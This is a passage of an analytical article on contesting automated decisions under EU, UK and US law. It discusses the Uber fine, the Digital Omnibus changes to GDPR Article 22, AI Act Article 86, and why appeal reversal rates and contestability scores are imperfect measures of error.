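Uber has appealed against the fine. According to TechRadar's *'A computer should not make decisions on its own'*, Uber says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually short and that people reviewed permanent deactivations. If those reviews were more than a formality, the permanent deactivations may fall outside Article 22. Uber also says drivers can now challenge them.

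A French human rights organisation complained on behalf of 171 of the drivers in 2020, and the authority imposed the fine on Uber six years later. The fine doesn't restore anyone's account or replace lost earnings. *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards* (Ponce Del Castillo, 2026) explains that the EU's Platform Work Directive also provides for human review for platform workers when an automated system supported a decision rather than making it.

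### Changes to the law

The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU rules on data and technology. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) criticised the Commission for wanting to move away from the general ban on fully automated decisions. Several governments also wanted to keep the ban. In April 2026, a compromise text from the presidency of the Council, which represents the member states, kept the ban and its limited exceptions.

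The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) explains that the compromise would make the contract exception easier to use. A bank could rely on it even if an employee could have made the decision. The applicant would keep her right to contest the decision, because Article 22(3) applies that right to decisions made under the contract exception. However, more people might receive automated refusals and have to appeal to reach a human.

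The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, negotiations will begin once the European Parliament agrees its own. The existing Article 22 remains in force in the meantime.

The Council's position could also affect access to evidence, because an operator could treat a request for personal data as excessive if the operator showed that the person had an abusive intention. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) gives the example of someone who sends many similar requests solely to harm the operator. An applicant who asked for her file again to check a correction would have no such intention, but she might have to argue this before she saw the file. Ponce Del Castillo also warns that people may find it harder to prove violations if operators no longer have to document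 certain activities.

The EU's AI Act provides a separate right to an explanation. Article 86 covers decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including ones that assess creditworthiness. If such a decision significantly affects a person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the operator to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even if a human took part in the decision, but Article 86 doesn't require anyone to review the decision.

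Under the original Act, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. In June 2026 the EU adopted an amendment that postpones duties for high-risk systems, with those for credit scoring delayed to December 2027. According to Digital Policy Alert, the provisions with new dates include Article 26(11), which requires operators to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Even if Article 86 already applies, people may not know there is a system to ask about until Article 26(11) takes effect.

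In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is more permissive than EU law. Mills & Reeve explain that an operator can now automate a decision on the grounds that this serves its legitimate interests, which isn't sufficient in the EU. The operator must still tell people about its automated decisions and offer them a way to contest these decisions, including human review.

In the United States, the Constitution prohibits state governments from depriving people of life, liberty or property without due process, which generally includes a chance to contest the decision. Lyons and colleagues cite AI Now Institute reports that some states used algorithms without giving people proper notice, an adequate explanation or enough information about how to appeal. People could sue, but many lacked the money or time, or didn't know their rights. The constitutional guarantee also doesn't cover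 a refusal by a private bank.

### Whether the GDPR gives access to the evidence

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already entitles people to the kinds of evidence they need to contest a decision. They present this as an arguable interpretation in their legal analysis, but treat it as settled at the end of the paper. Their case is much stronger for some kinds of evidence than for others.

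| Evidence | Legal basis they propose | Strength of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The values in her file | The operator's duty to correct inaccurate data | Strong, since Articles 15 and 16 also let her see and correct her data |
| Her payment history, which the model never used | Her right to express her point of view | Fairly strong for submitting it, weaker for making the bank give it weight |
| Answers to what-if queries | A broad right to an explanation | Uncertain, since the bank might choose which alternatives to explain |
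| Disagreement among equally good models | The right to an explanation and the duty to minimise errors | Weak, since the bank may have trained only one model |

The quoted duties to correct data and minimise errors come from Recital 71. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create obligations by themselves. A court could accept that the bank must keep errors low without requiring it to train a hundred models and tell the applicant how many of them approved her.

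*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* supports the argument for what-if queries, because the Court recognised the value of knowing how different data would change a result. But the bank could provide this information by sending her one counterfactual of its own choosing, which might not reveal the wrong entry.

The same judgment makes it harder for them to claim that ordinary explanations are insufficient under the GDPR. A counterfactual might satisfy her right to an explanation even though, as they argue, it isn't enough to overturn the refusal. Their best reply is that the right to contest is separate, and would mean little if she couldn't get the evidence she needs to use it.

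This reply doesn't show that she needs access to the model herself. A reviewer at the bank could run the model with her corrected contract and tell her the result. That might give her an effective appeal at much lower cost, but she would have to trust the reviewer to run the right model and try the right changes. Her own what-if access would be more valuable if the reviewer had an interest in upholding the refusal.

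The Court's procedure partly answers operators' objection that access to a model would expose their trade secrets, since an authority or court can examine information that the applicant doesn't see. It does little for someone who wants to settle the matter with the bank without starting a legal dispute.

### Reaching an appeal

Some people never get a review. Lyons and colleagues describe a survey by Myers West of 519 social media users about content moderation, the review and removal of posts by people and software. Of these users, 230 (44 per cent) had appealed. Some platforms had no review process. Others did not tell users how to appeal, or never told them the outcome.

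The survey helps to explain why people give up, but 44 per cent isn't the share of removed posts that leads to an appeal, because one person may have had many posts removed and appealed about only one. People with a complaint may also have been more willing to answer the survey. Because the moderation involved both humans and software, the figure doesn't show how often people contest automated decisions.

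Even a good review process may correct few errors, because many people drop out before they appeal. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses loans to 1,000 people. Of these, 60 per cent suspect an error, half of those find out how to appeal, and half of those who find out send an appeal. The bank receives 150 appeals and corrects 80 per cent of those decisions, so only 120 of the 1,000 people get their loans.

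A perfect review would raise the number of corrected decisions to 150. If the bank instead told everyone how to appeal, and the other percentages stayed the same, it would receive 300 appeals and correct 240 decisions. Most formal methods for judging objections improve the review, so they can't help people who drop out before it. Including clear instructions for appealing with the refusal might help more people than a better algorithm for assessing their arguments.

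### What a reversal rate measures

A high rate of successful appeals doesn't mean that most of an operator's decisions are wrong, because people choose whether to appeal, and those with good evidence are probably more likely to do so. The two invented banks below have identical appeal statistics. Their reviewers reverse every wrong refusal that reaches them and uphold every correct one.

| | First bank | Second bank |
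|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong refusals | 500 | 5,000 |
| Appeals against wrong refusals | 400 | 400 |
| Appeals against correct refusals | 100 | 100 |
| Reversal rate | 80% | 80% |
| Error rate among refusals | 5% | 50% |

At the first bank, 80 per cent of the people whom it wrongly refused appealed. At the second, only 8 per cent did. In general, let e be the share of refusals that are wrong, a the probability that someone appeals a wrong refusal, and c the probability that someone appeals a correct one. If the reviewers make no mistakes, the reversal rate is:

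ea / (ea + (1 − e)c)

An auditor who knows only the reversal rate can't calculate e, because many combinations of the three numbers give the same rate. Knowing the total number of refusals helps a little. Each bank reversed 400 of its 10,000 refusals, so at least 4 per cent were wrong. But the auditor has no information about the 9,500 refusals that nobody appealed, so the true figure could in principle be as high as 99 per cent.

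An audit of those 9,500 cases would narrow the range. Suppose an auditor checks 300 of them at random and finds 30 wrong refusals. This suggests about 950 wrong refusals among the cases without an appeal, and 1,350 in total, or 13.5 per cent. Allowing for chance in the sample, the rate is probably between 10 and 17 per cent. The auditor would need evidence from outside the bank's files, since a file with an outdated contract would otherwise look correct.

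Even this figure covers only refusals. People the bank wrongly approved have no reason to appeal, so their cases never appear in the appeal statistics. To estimate the error rate across all decisions, the auditor would also have to sample approvals.

A reversal doesn't always mean that the reviewer found a mistake in the original decision, and reviewers make mistakes too. A bank may reverse a refusal because the applicant sent in evidence the model never used, or because approving a small loan costs less than continuing the dispute. Reviewers who usually defer to the software will produce a low reversal rate whether or not the software is accurate. If humans had already checked some of the original decisions, the rate also measures their work. Published figures should therefore separate automated decisions from the rest, although the dispute over Uber's permanent deactivations suggests that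 operators and regulators may disagree about which decisions are automated.

A regulator that used the reversal rate as a target could also make appeals worse. A bank could lower its rate by correcting obvious errors before recording them as appeals, which would help applicants, or by upholding more refusals, which would harm them. The rate could fall by the same amount in either case.

### Scoring contestability

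A regulator could instead assess the appeal process itself. Moreira and colleagues propose doing this with a Contestability Assessment Scale, which combines more than twenty criteria into one score. Their definition of contestability, as Freiesleben and colleagues describe it, includes helping people analyse risks and holding operators accountable, as well as making decisions reversible.

A score based on such a broad definition may not predict whether an objector succeeds. For example, a bank could reasonably earn points for keeping excellent records and explaining its model clearly, since both help auditors, even if its reviewers have no power to approve a loan.

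Combining the criteria into one score can also hide a serious fault. On a scale of twenty equally weighted features, a bank that lacked only a way to submit an appeal would score 95 per cent, even though the other nineteen features would be almost useless to an applicant. A scale meant to protect applicants would need minimum requirements as well as a total.

Moreira and colleagues apply their scale in case studies, which can show what features a system lacks. Testing whether the score matters to objectors would require data on what happens to them. Researchers could score several lenders, then have independent auditors identify wrong refusals at each, including those nobody had appealed. If the scale works, lenders with higher scores should correct a larger share of these errors, and sooner.

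The researchers should also check how often each lender reverses correct refusals, because a bank that approved everyone who complained would correct every error that reached it. They would need to compare lenders with similar customers. Otherwise a high score might appear to work only because a bank's customers had better documents or more experience of complaining.
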